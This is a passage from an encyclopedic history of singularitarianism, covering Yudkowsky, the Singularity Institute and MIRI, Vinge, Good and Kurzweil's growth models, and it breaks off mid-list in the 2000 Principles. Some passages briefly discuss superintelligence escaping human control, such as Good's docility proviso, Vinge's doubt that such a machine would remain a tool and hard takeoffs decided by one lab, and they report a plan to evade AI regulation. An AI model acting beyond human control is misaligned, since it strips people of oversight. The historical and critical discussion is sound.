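# Singularitarianism and the ideal of a Singularity that benefits all humanity

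## What singularitarianism is and where it came from

Singularitarianism is a movement whose members want people to use technology to create intelligence greater than their own, and want all of humanity to benefit from it. It grew out of internet mailing lists in the 1990s. Its central figure in those years was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher who wrote its first programme and in 2000 co-founded its main organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea to a wide public.

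The Singularity is the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence. Kurzweil uses the term for a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Friendly AI is the Singularity Institute's name for an AI whose designers have given it goals that are good for people and remain so.

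Singularitarianism came out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits such as ageing and death. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an early guide to the movement, Gordon Worley explained that singularitarians, unlike other transhumanists, work only on technologies that lead to the Singularity, because a greater intelligence would either deliver other advances quickly or make them pointless.

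A greater intelligence could also serve one person, one company or nobody. The movement's aim therefore raises the question of what it would mean for the Singularity to benefit everyone, and what that would take. Members have answered this question in quite different ways, though it hardly comes up in the earliest documents.

### The Extropian setting

Singularitarianism began within Extropianism, the libertarian branch of transhumanism in the 1990s. Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, started *Extropy* magazine with Tom Morrow in 1988, and the two founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, himself a participant, tells this history in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). More's principles included "boundless expansion", "self-transformation" and "spontaneous order". The last of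 these expressed Extropianism's libertarian politics, and More later replaced it with "open society".

The glossary that More (2001) compiled for the group gives a fair idea of its character. It lists "hubris" as the collective noun for Extropians. It defines "deathism" as the attitude of people who accept or glorify death, and "arch-anarchy" as the view that we should try to void all limits on our freedom, including the laws of nature.

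Bostrom thinks the Extropy Institute's mailing list mattered more than its conferences, since many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-nineties. According to the forum post *a double feature on the extropians*, prominent Extropians included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In September 1998, Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who had popularised the idea of a technological singularity, joined a two-week argument about it on the list. A selection of fifteen posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) survives. Bostrom reported in 2005 that transhumanists still disagreed about the Singularity. Some thought it likely, while others did not expect AI to bring very sudden change.

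Transhumanists also aimed to include everyone. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 for people of all political views, and Bostrom described the transhumanist agenda as making enhancement safely available to all persons. That agenda concerned access to many separate technologies, whereas singularitarians placed their hopes in a single event, which makes the question of who benefits much more pressing.

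### The word and the man who took it over

Mark Plus, an Extropian whose real name is Mark Potts, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 to mean someone who believes the concept of a Singularity. Yudkowsky later quoted the definition differently, as a person who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history. Under either definition, a Singularitarian only has to hold or promote an opinion.

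The word's original use is hard to check because its first years have left little trace. In *Re: Nextropians* (1999), Yudkowsky was horrified when another member told him that the Extropian list had once admitted only paying subscribers, forbidden them to copy posts to outsiders, and kept no archive of its early days. In his glossary, More credits Plus with coining a different word in 1991, "evoluture", for an organism produced by evolution. The glossary has no entry for "singularitarian", but in December 2001 More mentioned it as one of the obvious terms he still had to add, so the word was familiar in Extropian circles by then.

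Yudkowsky got the idea from Vinge, who used "singularity" in this sense in a 1983 article for the magazine *Omni*, the earliest such use that contributors to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction have found. Yudkowsky came across it in a library copy of Vinge's story collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage about human history reaching "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalls thinking first that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

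A few months later, in 1996, he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". It starts from a question that Papworth (2005) quotes in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*: if computing speeds double every two years, what happens when AIs running on those computers do the research? Within two years he admitted he had got large chunks of the essay wrong.

He also wanted to separate the idea of the Singularity from the Extropian label. Twirlip of Greymist's *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (1996) preserves a December exchange in which Yudkowsky urged fellow list members to avoid the word "Extropian" unless they needed it, because "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". On the Alignment Forum's page about the term "Singularitarian", Yudkowsky recalls that when he decided to build a movement, he asked Mark Plus for ownership of the word, and Plus gave it to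 him. He adds that he defines it to involve activism.

### A mailing list and a plan

The movement got its own forum in April 1999, when Yudkowsky's *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999) announced a mailing list for people who wanted to bring the Singularity about "as fast as possible". His reasons were that the Extropian list had too little talk about what to do now, too few people with the resources to do anything, and too many bad posts.

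He approved each member himself and required applicants to have time, brains, influence or money. Since the movement had plenty of brains and little money, he expected to relax the dedication requirement enough to admit "any random millionaire" who was interested. When someone asked whether the list was only for the rich, he replied in *Singularitarians policy* (1999) that it was also for volunteers, writers, students and researchers. People who were merely curious would get only a weekly summary.

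In the movement's first forum of its own, Yudkowsky ruled out philosophy, ethics and morality, apart from brief mentions, along with any discussion of whether a given future is desirable in principle. He called such questions legitimate and sent people to the Extropian list to discuss them, because he wanted to stop a working group from turning into a debating society. His rules also made the question of who ought to benefit from the Singularity off topic.

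It does appear, but only barely, in the programme that Yudkowsky (1999) set out in *The Plan to Singularity*. He proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time, until it passed the human level. He set 2010 as the target and preferred 2005, treating both dates as deadlines rather than forecasts. He thought nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he wanted AI to arrive before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology.

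He argued that no small group could write such a program alone, so he proposed that volunteers develop the core architecture as open-source software, as they had developed the Linux operating system. Companies would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and the resulting industry would supply money, hardware and further improvements. A nonprofit, which he already called the Singularity Institute, would pay for the first prototype and the final project. He hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would fund it and did not count on money from the middle class.

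In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky defined success as the existence of at least one transhuman, a being beyond the human level, with enough power to prevent catastrophe and take the next step. He defined failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the Solar System. He then added, in a single sentence, that he thought most Singularitarians wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, so that billions of deaths "would probably count as at least a partial failure". He did not include this wish in his own definition of success.

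In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky treats the public mainly as a source of trouble. The easiest path he described required rich supporters, willing programmers and politicians who did not interfere, and he wanted the movement to be ready to oppose or evade AI regulation. He noticed that this left ordinary people out of what he called humanity's victory, but he judged the ethical question "somewhat moot" because he thought the idea was too powerful to stay within a technical minority and everybody would eventually hear of it.

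In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky changed the meaning of "Singularitarian" from someone who believes in the Singularity to someone who acts on that belief. He excluded anyone who wanted the Singularity only for their own benefit.

### The Singularity Institute, from founding to renaming

Yudkowsky founded the Institute in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. Its founding immediately made much of the *Plan* obsolete, as he acknowledged in a note added at the top. He now believed that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had thought. He abandoned the open-source method, and an industry was perhaps no longer necessary. A private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, rather than the work being distributed across the planet as he had first wanted. A handful of people would therefore build something that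 affected everybody, and what the rest of humanity got out of it would depend on how they built it.

The Institute changed how it described its purpose over the following decade. A passage that Nicolas Nova copied onto his blog in *The Singularity Institute* (2004) describes it as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) gives its mission as "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". The plan assumes that such intelligence is coming. Its goal is to make the outcome beneficial rather than simply to bring it about, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues had by then stopped believing that a superintelligence would automatically be benevolent.

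Kurzweil, meanwhile, had given the word a different meaning. In *The Singularity Is Near*, which includes a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", he defines a singularitarian as anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it implies for his or her own life. This definition, which most general readers would have encountered, doesn't require activism or mention the rest of humanity.

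For some years the two camps took part in the same events. The Institute began operating in Silicon Valley in 2005 and held the first Singularity Summit, a public conference, the next year, with the cooperation of Stanford University and money from the investor Peter Thiel. Kurzweil spoke at the Summits. In 2009 he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, to prepare future leaders for accelerating technological change. It was less like a university than a training and networking programme for entrepreneurs, who paid tens of thousands of dollars to attend.

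In December 2012 the Institute sold the Summit, its web domain and its own name to Singularity University, and at the end of January 2013 it announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. The sale was the immediate reason for the new name, but the name probably also suited the staff, who had written in the 2011 plan that they wanted to hand their training courses in rational thinking to another organisation and concentrate on Friendly AI. Today MIRI campaigns for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, the opposite of the earlier aim to move "as fast as possible".

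### How large it was, and who still uses the name

Nobody kept a list of Singularitarians, so the evidence of their number is indirect. According to Bostrom, the World Transhumanist Association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries in 2005, but these included transhumanists of every kind. By the Singularity Institute's own figures for 2011, the Summit drew about 1,000 people a year, and its discussion site LessWrong, which dealt with rationality more than with the Singularity, had over 100,000 visitors a month. The Institute itself was small enough that its staff planned to spend an extra $500,000 in donations on two more researchers, a summer school and some prizes. The number of people who worked for the Singularity in Yudkowsky's sense was probably far below even the Summit's attendance.

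Size may be the wrong way to judge the Singularitarians, since Worley wrote that they had no interest in spreading their ideas to everyone and wanted to find the people who could help. The ideas did reach some of those people. The Institute's president, Michael Vassar, quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had written in 2010 that such ideas were guiding principles for many of the most influential technologists in Silicon Valley. Vassar was introducing a plan meant partly for donors, so he had reason to choose a quotation that made the ideas look influential.

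The name has been less popular than the ideas. Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist writer, said in Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) that few people were willing to call themselves Singularitarians. Cannon (2016), in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, complained that others assumed he was one whenever he spoke of transhumanism or Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, some writers now use the word more loosely, for anyone who predicts a technological singularity, and Yudkowsky has suggested, perhaps as a joke, that those who keep to the activist sense call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

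The British futurist David Wood still puts the word "singularitarian" on his business card. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, he defines it through beliefs about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with at least the common sense and general knowledge of a human being. He holds that AGI is possible, could arrive within a few decades, and would fundamentally change human existence. He also holds that it would be very hard to control once it began to emerge, and that the results could be deeply harmful or profoundly good. Yudkowsky required his recruits in 1999 to be trying to bring the Singularity about, but Wood asks people only to agree that it may be coming and that a good outcome is far from certain.

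## Three meanings of the Singularity

Singularitarians used "Singularity" for at least three different events. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the uses into the event horizon, intelligence explosion and accelerating change schools. He gave each school a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

The event horizon is Vinge's idea. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a future made by better minds will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. Yudkowsky credits the intelligence explosion to the statistician I. J. Good and to himself. Its core claim is that smarter minds will be better at making minds smarter. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until a superintelligence emerges. Accelerating change is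 Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up further progress, so people who judge by the recent past expect too little change. Its strong claim is that growth follows smooth curves, so one can predict when inventions, including AI, will arrive.

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending Moore's law to 2099, for example, means predicting what minds far above the human level will do, which the strong event horizon claim rules out. It also assumes that progress will keep its present pace after those minds take over the research, which the strong intelligence explosion claim rules out. He also listed a fourth, mocking use of the word, for a religion of nerds, and criticized definitions that came without an argument. The old Extropian FAQ, for instance, defined the Singularity as the moment when technology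 develops fastest, just before it slows down, and he asked what was supposed to follow from that.

### Vinge's event horizon

Vinge set out his version at a NASA symposium in an essay called *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Within thirty years, he wrote, people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways in which this might happen:

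- Computers might "wake up" and exceed human intelligence.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman being.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

All but the biological route depend on better hardware. Hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades, and Vinge based his date largely on that trend. A colleague, Charles Platt, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, four years of that range remain.

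Vinge argued for a break in history by analogy with the difference between humans and other animals. Animals adapt to problems about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals, and at that point "our models must be discarded". Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first, because those who tried to extrapolate technology carefully kept meeting "an opaque wall across the future".

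He also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is equivalent to a human mind but runs much faster, while a strongly superhuman mind is qualitatively better. His example was that a thousand years of accelerated dog thought might never produce one human insight. He thought that most speculation dealt with the weak kind and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow the Singularity.

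Yudkowsky illustrated the strong claim of unpredictability with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose moves you can predict only if you play at its level. The example doesn't fully support the claim, because a poor player who can't name Deep Blue's next move can still predict quite safely that it will win, since its aim is known. Vinge did not claim total ignorance. He thought human extinction was possible, expected competition between countries and companies to defeat any ban, and wrote that people still had the freedom to set the initial conditions. A Singularitarian has to believe something like this, since nobody can work for a good outcome without some idea of which actions lead to it.

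Vinge also took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would not happen. He wrote in 1993 that if designers could not automate the complexity of their own work, hardware performance would level off early in the twenty-first century and nothing would ever wake up. In a talk, Vinge (2005) half-seriously proposed a law to explain such a failure, under which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power.

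### Good's intelligence explosion

The runaway in Vinge's essay comes from Good, who was working in Oxford and at the Atlas Computer Laboratory. Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good (1962) had already sketched the idea, proposing to start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and the level of a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

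The mature argument is short enough to give step by step:

1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any human being in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any human can.
4. If humans designed it, then it can design a machine better than itself.
5. Its successor can do the same, and so can every machine after that.

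Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. The first such machine, he wrote, would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Vinge quoted this proviso but thought Good had not followed it up. In Vinge's view, such a machine would not be our tool, any more than we are the tools of rabbits.

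The fourth step is implicit in Good's text, and the philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) argues for superintelligence from three premises. The first is that there will be human-level AI. The second is that if there is, there will soon be AI that surpasses the most intelligent human. The third is that if there is AI of that kind, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise allows for exceptions such as wars, bans, lack of interest and other "defeaters". Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later stage.

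For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine that people could in principle simulate. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. The second premise requires a method that engineers can keep improving. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, he remarked, but doing it better won't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain has a similar limitation, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. A program or a learning algorithm is easier to improve.

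Good's argument depends on the last premise, and Chalmers found its weak point in what he called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without proportionate increases, machines could keep improving forever without an explosion. If a gain of 10 percent allowed a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the machines would never get more than about 21 percent beyond where they started.

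Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing. Chalmers showed that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require it to be. The argument requires one ability that helps produce more of itself, such as programming skill, and other abilities that increase with it. But he noted that the things people care about may not increase with it. For example, an explosion in the capacity to do science is more plausible than one in the capacity to be happy.

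### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) based his argument for the Singularity on evolution in general, without singling out a machine that designs its successor. An evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to make the next, so better tools arrive sooner and the rate of progress grows exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on it, and the rate of growth itself begins to grow. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential and another takes over, which Kurzweil called a paradigm shift.

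Ray Kurzweil treated technology as a continuation of biological evolution. The first cells took billions of years to appear, the major changes of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, while the World Wide Web became ubiquitous in less than ten years.

His best evidence comes from computing. For 49 machines built over the twentieth century, he plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought. He used a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, and the points curved upwards. The time it took for speed at a given cost to double had fallen from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote.

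A small mathematical model accompanies the data. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum buys. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W and that new knowledge accumulates in proportion to V. Together these give

dW/dt = kW, and so W = W₀e^(kt),

which is ordinary exponential growth from an initial stock of knowledge W₀. (Kurzweil wrote W as an integral that starts from zero. Taken literally, this keeps W at zero forever, so the model needs some knowledge to start with.)

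To explain the upward curve he added N, the total spending on computation, and let it grow exponentially by itself. With N = e^(gt), the equation becomes

dW/dt = ke^(gt)W, and so W = W₀ exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

This is double exponential growth: an exponential sits inside the exponent. Kurzweil printed a different solution, V = Ca(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). Multiplying out its exponents gives a constant raised to the power t², so the growth rate rises along a straight line and not exponentially, as he claimed. His assumptions do lead to the double exponential he wanted, though, and the curve he fitted to the data is a real one:

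calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

The fitted curve gives doubling times of about 2.8 years in 1930, 2.0 in 1958 and 1.2 in 2000, close to those he read off his data. It also reproduces his forecasts. He estimated that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection. On the curve, $1,000 buys that much computation around 2023, and the computation of ten billion brains around 2049. From 2000 onwards he counted a simpler kind of calculation that he thought was at least a hundred times cheaper, which brings the dates forward by about six years.

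### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

However steep they look, both of Kurzweil's curves have a finite value on every date. To reach infinity on a particular day, growth needs a stronger feedback, for example

dW/dt = kW², and so W = W₀/(1 − kW₀t),

where W becomes infinite at t = 1/(kW₀). With W₀ = 1 and k = 0.05 a year, W has only doubled after ten years. It reaches 20 after nineteen years and 200 after 19.9, and at twenty years the formula breaks down.

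Changing one assumption in Kurzweil's model produces this law. He let spending rise independently of W. If the resources devoted to research instead rise in proportion to W, then resources multiplied by computing power are proportional to W². This is roughly what happens when computers become the researchers. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay, as Chalmers quotes it, has the same structure. In it, AIs need two years of their own working time to double computing speed, so the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

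In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec found that if x grows at a rate proportional to a power of x, it reaches infinity at some date when the power is even slightly above 1, but never does when the power is exactly 1. The table adds a case below 1 for comparison.

| Growth law, with x = 1 at the start | Solution | Infinite at a finite date? |
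|---|---|---|
| dx/dt = √x | (1 + t/2)² | No |
| dx/dt = x | e^t | No |
| dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) | e^(e^t − 1), a double exponential | No |
| dx/dt = x^1.1 | (10/(10 − t))¹⁰ | Yes, at t = 10 |
| dx/dt = x² | 1/(1 − t) | Yes, at t = 1 |

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, often because it goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains Kurzweil's term this way, with the rate of progress as the function. But the explanation doesn't fit his exponential law. Kurzweil conceded in 2001 that the growth rates stay finite and that the rupture exists only from the limited standpoint of present-day humans. An exponential curve also has no special point, because the past looks flat and the future steep from anywhere on it, so Kurzweil has to choose the date of his Singularity by some other test. Vinge, however, said in a 2005 talk that a singularity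 is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing need become infinite there.

Real data can follow, for a while, a growth law that reaches infinity at a fixed date. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted such a law to two thousand years of human population data, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, tested this on data up to 2023 and found that population entered this kind of growth around 1700, with an extrapolated date of 2030. On the date predicted in 1960, there were a little over eight billion people on Earth. An infinity in a growth law is best read as a sign that the law will stop holding before then. Chalmers accepted this for AI too, since physics sets limits, but he thought those limits probably lie far above the human level.

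The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that it would require very fast growth to continue across several orders of magnitude, and that good ideas get harder to find as a field advances. For example, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry added enough money and staff to offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

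These figures are a reason not to take Good's explosion for granted, but they don't settle whether it would happen. They measure how fast the problems got harder while humans did the research, and the supply of human researchers grows slowly. If AI systems can do the research, their number and speed grow with the computing power they help to create. Whether the power in Moravec's equation ends up above or below 1 depends on whether this growth outweighs the increasing difficulty of the problems. In later work Yudkowsky treated the intelligence explosion as an open problem about the growth rates that come from reinvesting intelligence in itself.

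### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known figure is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. This follows from his claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade, but only under one way of counting.

If each decade counts at the rate of progress reached by its end, the first decade yields 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If each decade counts at its starting rate, the total is 10,230. The correct total for smooth growth is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,760 years. Kurzweil evidently used the end-of-decade rates. He also wrote that a century of progress would fit into the next 25 years, and those rates give exactly 100 years for that period, while continuous growth gives 67. In *Kurzweil's Law*, a talk hosted by the Long Now Foundation, Kurzweil (2005)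 put the next ninety years at 10,000 years of progress, and the same method gives 10,220.

An error of a third hardly matters in a forecast this bold, but it is harder to say what the years measure. Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* points out that if progress has always doubled every ten years, the decade from 1992 to 2002 contained as much of it as the previous million years. The arithmetic is right. Kurzweil can reply that doubling was slower in the past, which leaves more progress in the earlier period, but this only partly answers the objection. He estimates that the whole twentieth century amounted to 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. The first decade of the twenty-first century, with about 14 such years, should therefore have brought more than half as much change as the entire twentieth. That may be defensible for the speed of chips, but it is very hard to believe of human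 knowledge or well-being.

TCS Daily (2005) used the doubling to make a testable forecast. If innovation drives productivity, then American productivity growth of 3.5 percent a year should have become 7 percent in the decade to 2015 and 14 percent in the decade to 2025. An average income of $35,000 would have grown to over $250,000, adjusted for inflation. Nothing like this happened. Kurzweil hadn't made the forecast himself, but the result suggests that what he measures can grow quickly while productivity and incomes grow slowly.

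### The critics and Kurzweil's replies

Critics have long suspected that the acceleration comes from the choice of milestones. People remember recent inventions in more detail than the distant past, so almost any list of great events will cluster near the present. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists from different sources and finding the same pattern. This clears him of picking events to suit himself, but it doesn't remove the bias, which the lists' compilers would all have shared.

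The most common objection is that exponential growth always runs out of some resource. Rabbits in a new country multiply until the food is gone, and their growth levels off into an S-curve. Kurzweil agreed that this is true of each individual technology. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. But he counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology to sustain exponential growth in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth. He also argued that the resources of an evolutionary process are its own earlier products and the variety of its surroundings, and that the physical limits of matter and energy would not restrict growth in this century.

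The reply has some merit, because computing did survive four changes of method. But four cases are too few to establish a law, and the law does not guarantee that the next method will be ready when the old one fails. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) summed up the idea as exponential growth taken to its logical conclusion, and judged the story too simple.

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess started from Kurzweil's statement that the achievements of the twentieth century would fit into twenty years at the pace of 2000, then into fourteen, then into seven. Bess kept halving the interval, and after fifteen steps a century's worth of change took eight hours, which he called absurd. But intervals that start at fourteen years and keep halving add up to 28 years, so Bess was describing growth that becomes infinite at a fixed date. If the rate of progress instead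 doubles every decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress at the 2000 pace take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals start close to Kurzweil's but then shrink far more slowly. Bess's other objection is harder to answer. He thinks Kurzweil treats history as a process with a built-in goal, and he reminds readers how close the Cuban missile crisis came to ending it.

Some critics accepted the hardware curves but denied that much about minds follows from them. According to Chalmers, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued along these lines in 2005 and was sceptical of any timeline measured in decades. But in a 2023 interview, Hofstadter called the collapse of his old beliefs about AI traumatic and said he feared that AI would soon eclipse human beings. Chalmers thought software was the bottleneck and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about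 2040. Kurzweil had never claimed that hardware was enough. He expected engineers to get the software by copying the brain, which microscopic robots would scan from inside the capillaries by 2030.

### The forecasts for 2029 and 2045

Several of the older dates have passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Good expected one within the twentieth century, and Yudkowsky gave 2021 in his 1996 essay, a date he later disowned.

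Kurzweil's predicted dates have not yet arrived, and accounts of his prediction for 2029 differ. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports that his 2005 book predicts a machine will be able to pass a Turing test by then, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes a much stronger version, that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do".

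Three years before the deadline, the forecast looks far more reasonable than it did in 2005. AI systems now do much of the writing, programming and mathematics that once seemed to need a human mind. They can't yet do everything that any person can, especially tasks that need hands and eyes. Kurzweil was partly right about how AI would develop. He expected engineers to build these systems by scanning the brain, which they didn't do, but he also predicted in 2001 that computers would learn to read in the 2010s and then work through the world's literature, which is a fair description of how engineers train language models.

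Kurzweil based the date of 2045 on a calculation about hardware. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that, by this calculation, $1,000 should buy 10²⁶ operations a second by the mid-2040s. At that price, a trillion dollars a year would buy 10³⁵ operations a second, a billion times the capacity of ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. Kurzweil regarded this as enough to transform human life, but he chose the factor of a billion himself, since the curve has no natural threshold.

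The calculation also assumes very rapid growth in computing per dollar. AI Impacts gives his figure for the early 2030s as 10¹⁷ per $1,000. Reaching 10²⁶ from there takes thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months, more than twice as fast as the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. Progress in AI since 2005 has made his 2029 date more credible, but not this price curve. Letters from Prometheus credits Kurzweil with a good sense of the direction of change, but observes that few trends stay as strong for twenty years and that he is weaker on how society adopts inventions.

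### Who would be affected, and how suddenly

The schools also differ over who would decide what happens. Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition lasts years and people may dispute when it began, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He put Kurzweil among those who expect a soft takeoff. Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which he imagined as the climax of an arms race or the by-product of an innocent experiment.

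In a hard takeoff, one laboratory could determine the outcome for everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may determine the future of all intelligent life that originates on Earth. People elsewhere would be affected even without access to the technology, and they would have no chance to bargain over its effects. Whether the Singularity benefited humanity would depend on how the builders had designed the machine before starting it.

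An explosion could also be less concentrated. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes between improvements that AI makes to software, to chip designs and to chip production. Software has the shortest delays, and AI will probably automate work on it first. If software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, it could happen inside a single company that already owns the computers. If chip production also has to improve, the explosion would require new factories, which take years to build and involve suppliers and governments in many countries. More people would then have time to object and some bargaining power.

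Vinge hoped to spread control in another way, by amplifying human intelligence through better links between people and computers. He favoured this approach because thousands of researchers were already working on such links and could keep up with events as the runaway approached. His friend Mike Gannis replied that human minds are the product of millions of years of violent evolution, and joked that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge agreed that the danger was real. He wanted the research to be public and to benefit as many people as possible, because he thought humanity as a whole was already wiser than any one person.

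In Kurzweil's account, better technology reaches people as products over decades, so there is no moment when anyone could seize control. He expects falling prices to bring it to the poor. People gradually merge with their machines, and he imagines that superhuman intelligences will use a trivial part of their capacity to look after those who choose not to. The outcome for humanity then depends much more on what people can afford and how long they have to wait than on the goals of any single machine.

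## Who counts as a Singularitarian: the Principles of 2000

If a few people could settle the outcome of the Singularity for everyone, it matters who they are and what they want from it. Yudkowsky tried to define who belonged to the movement in the Principles, which he dated 1 January 2000 and revised in April 2001. He imagined the world a few years before the Singularity, with an AI on every personal computer and programmers openly discussing how to start it. By then everyone who took the Singularity seriously would be trying to influence it, and he wanted a definition that would still distinguish Singularitarians from the rest.

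In his preface, Yudkowsky defines a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, and who works to that end. These criteria alone would include someone who planned to become the greater intelligence and leave everyone else behind, but the principle he called Globalism excludes that person. Globalism is the closest his definition comes to a rule that the Singularity must be for all humanity, though it requires less than most readers would expect.

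### Four definitions and five descriptions

In an early draft, Yudkowsky tried to make every principle an absolute test that would apply even to an AI. Most of them then needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. Four survived, and he called them definitional:

- Singularity: what people believe about the event shapes their personalities, although Yudkowsky thought it should make little difference to what they do.
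- Activism: a Singularitarian acts to make the Singularity more likely. Yudkowsky treated this as a matter of degree, with 25 percent for helping when an opportunity arises, 50 percent for looking for opportunities and 80 percent for planning and creating them.
- Ultratechnology: the Singularity is a natural event that people cause with technology, "something really cool that happens when we press a button".
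- Globalism: a Singularitarian wants a Singularity that happens to the whole human race, not a private one.

He called the other five descriptive. They record what most Singularitarians think, and a person can reject them and still be one:

- Apotheosis: the Singularity might give every human being a life of endless growth.
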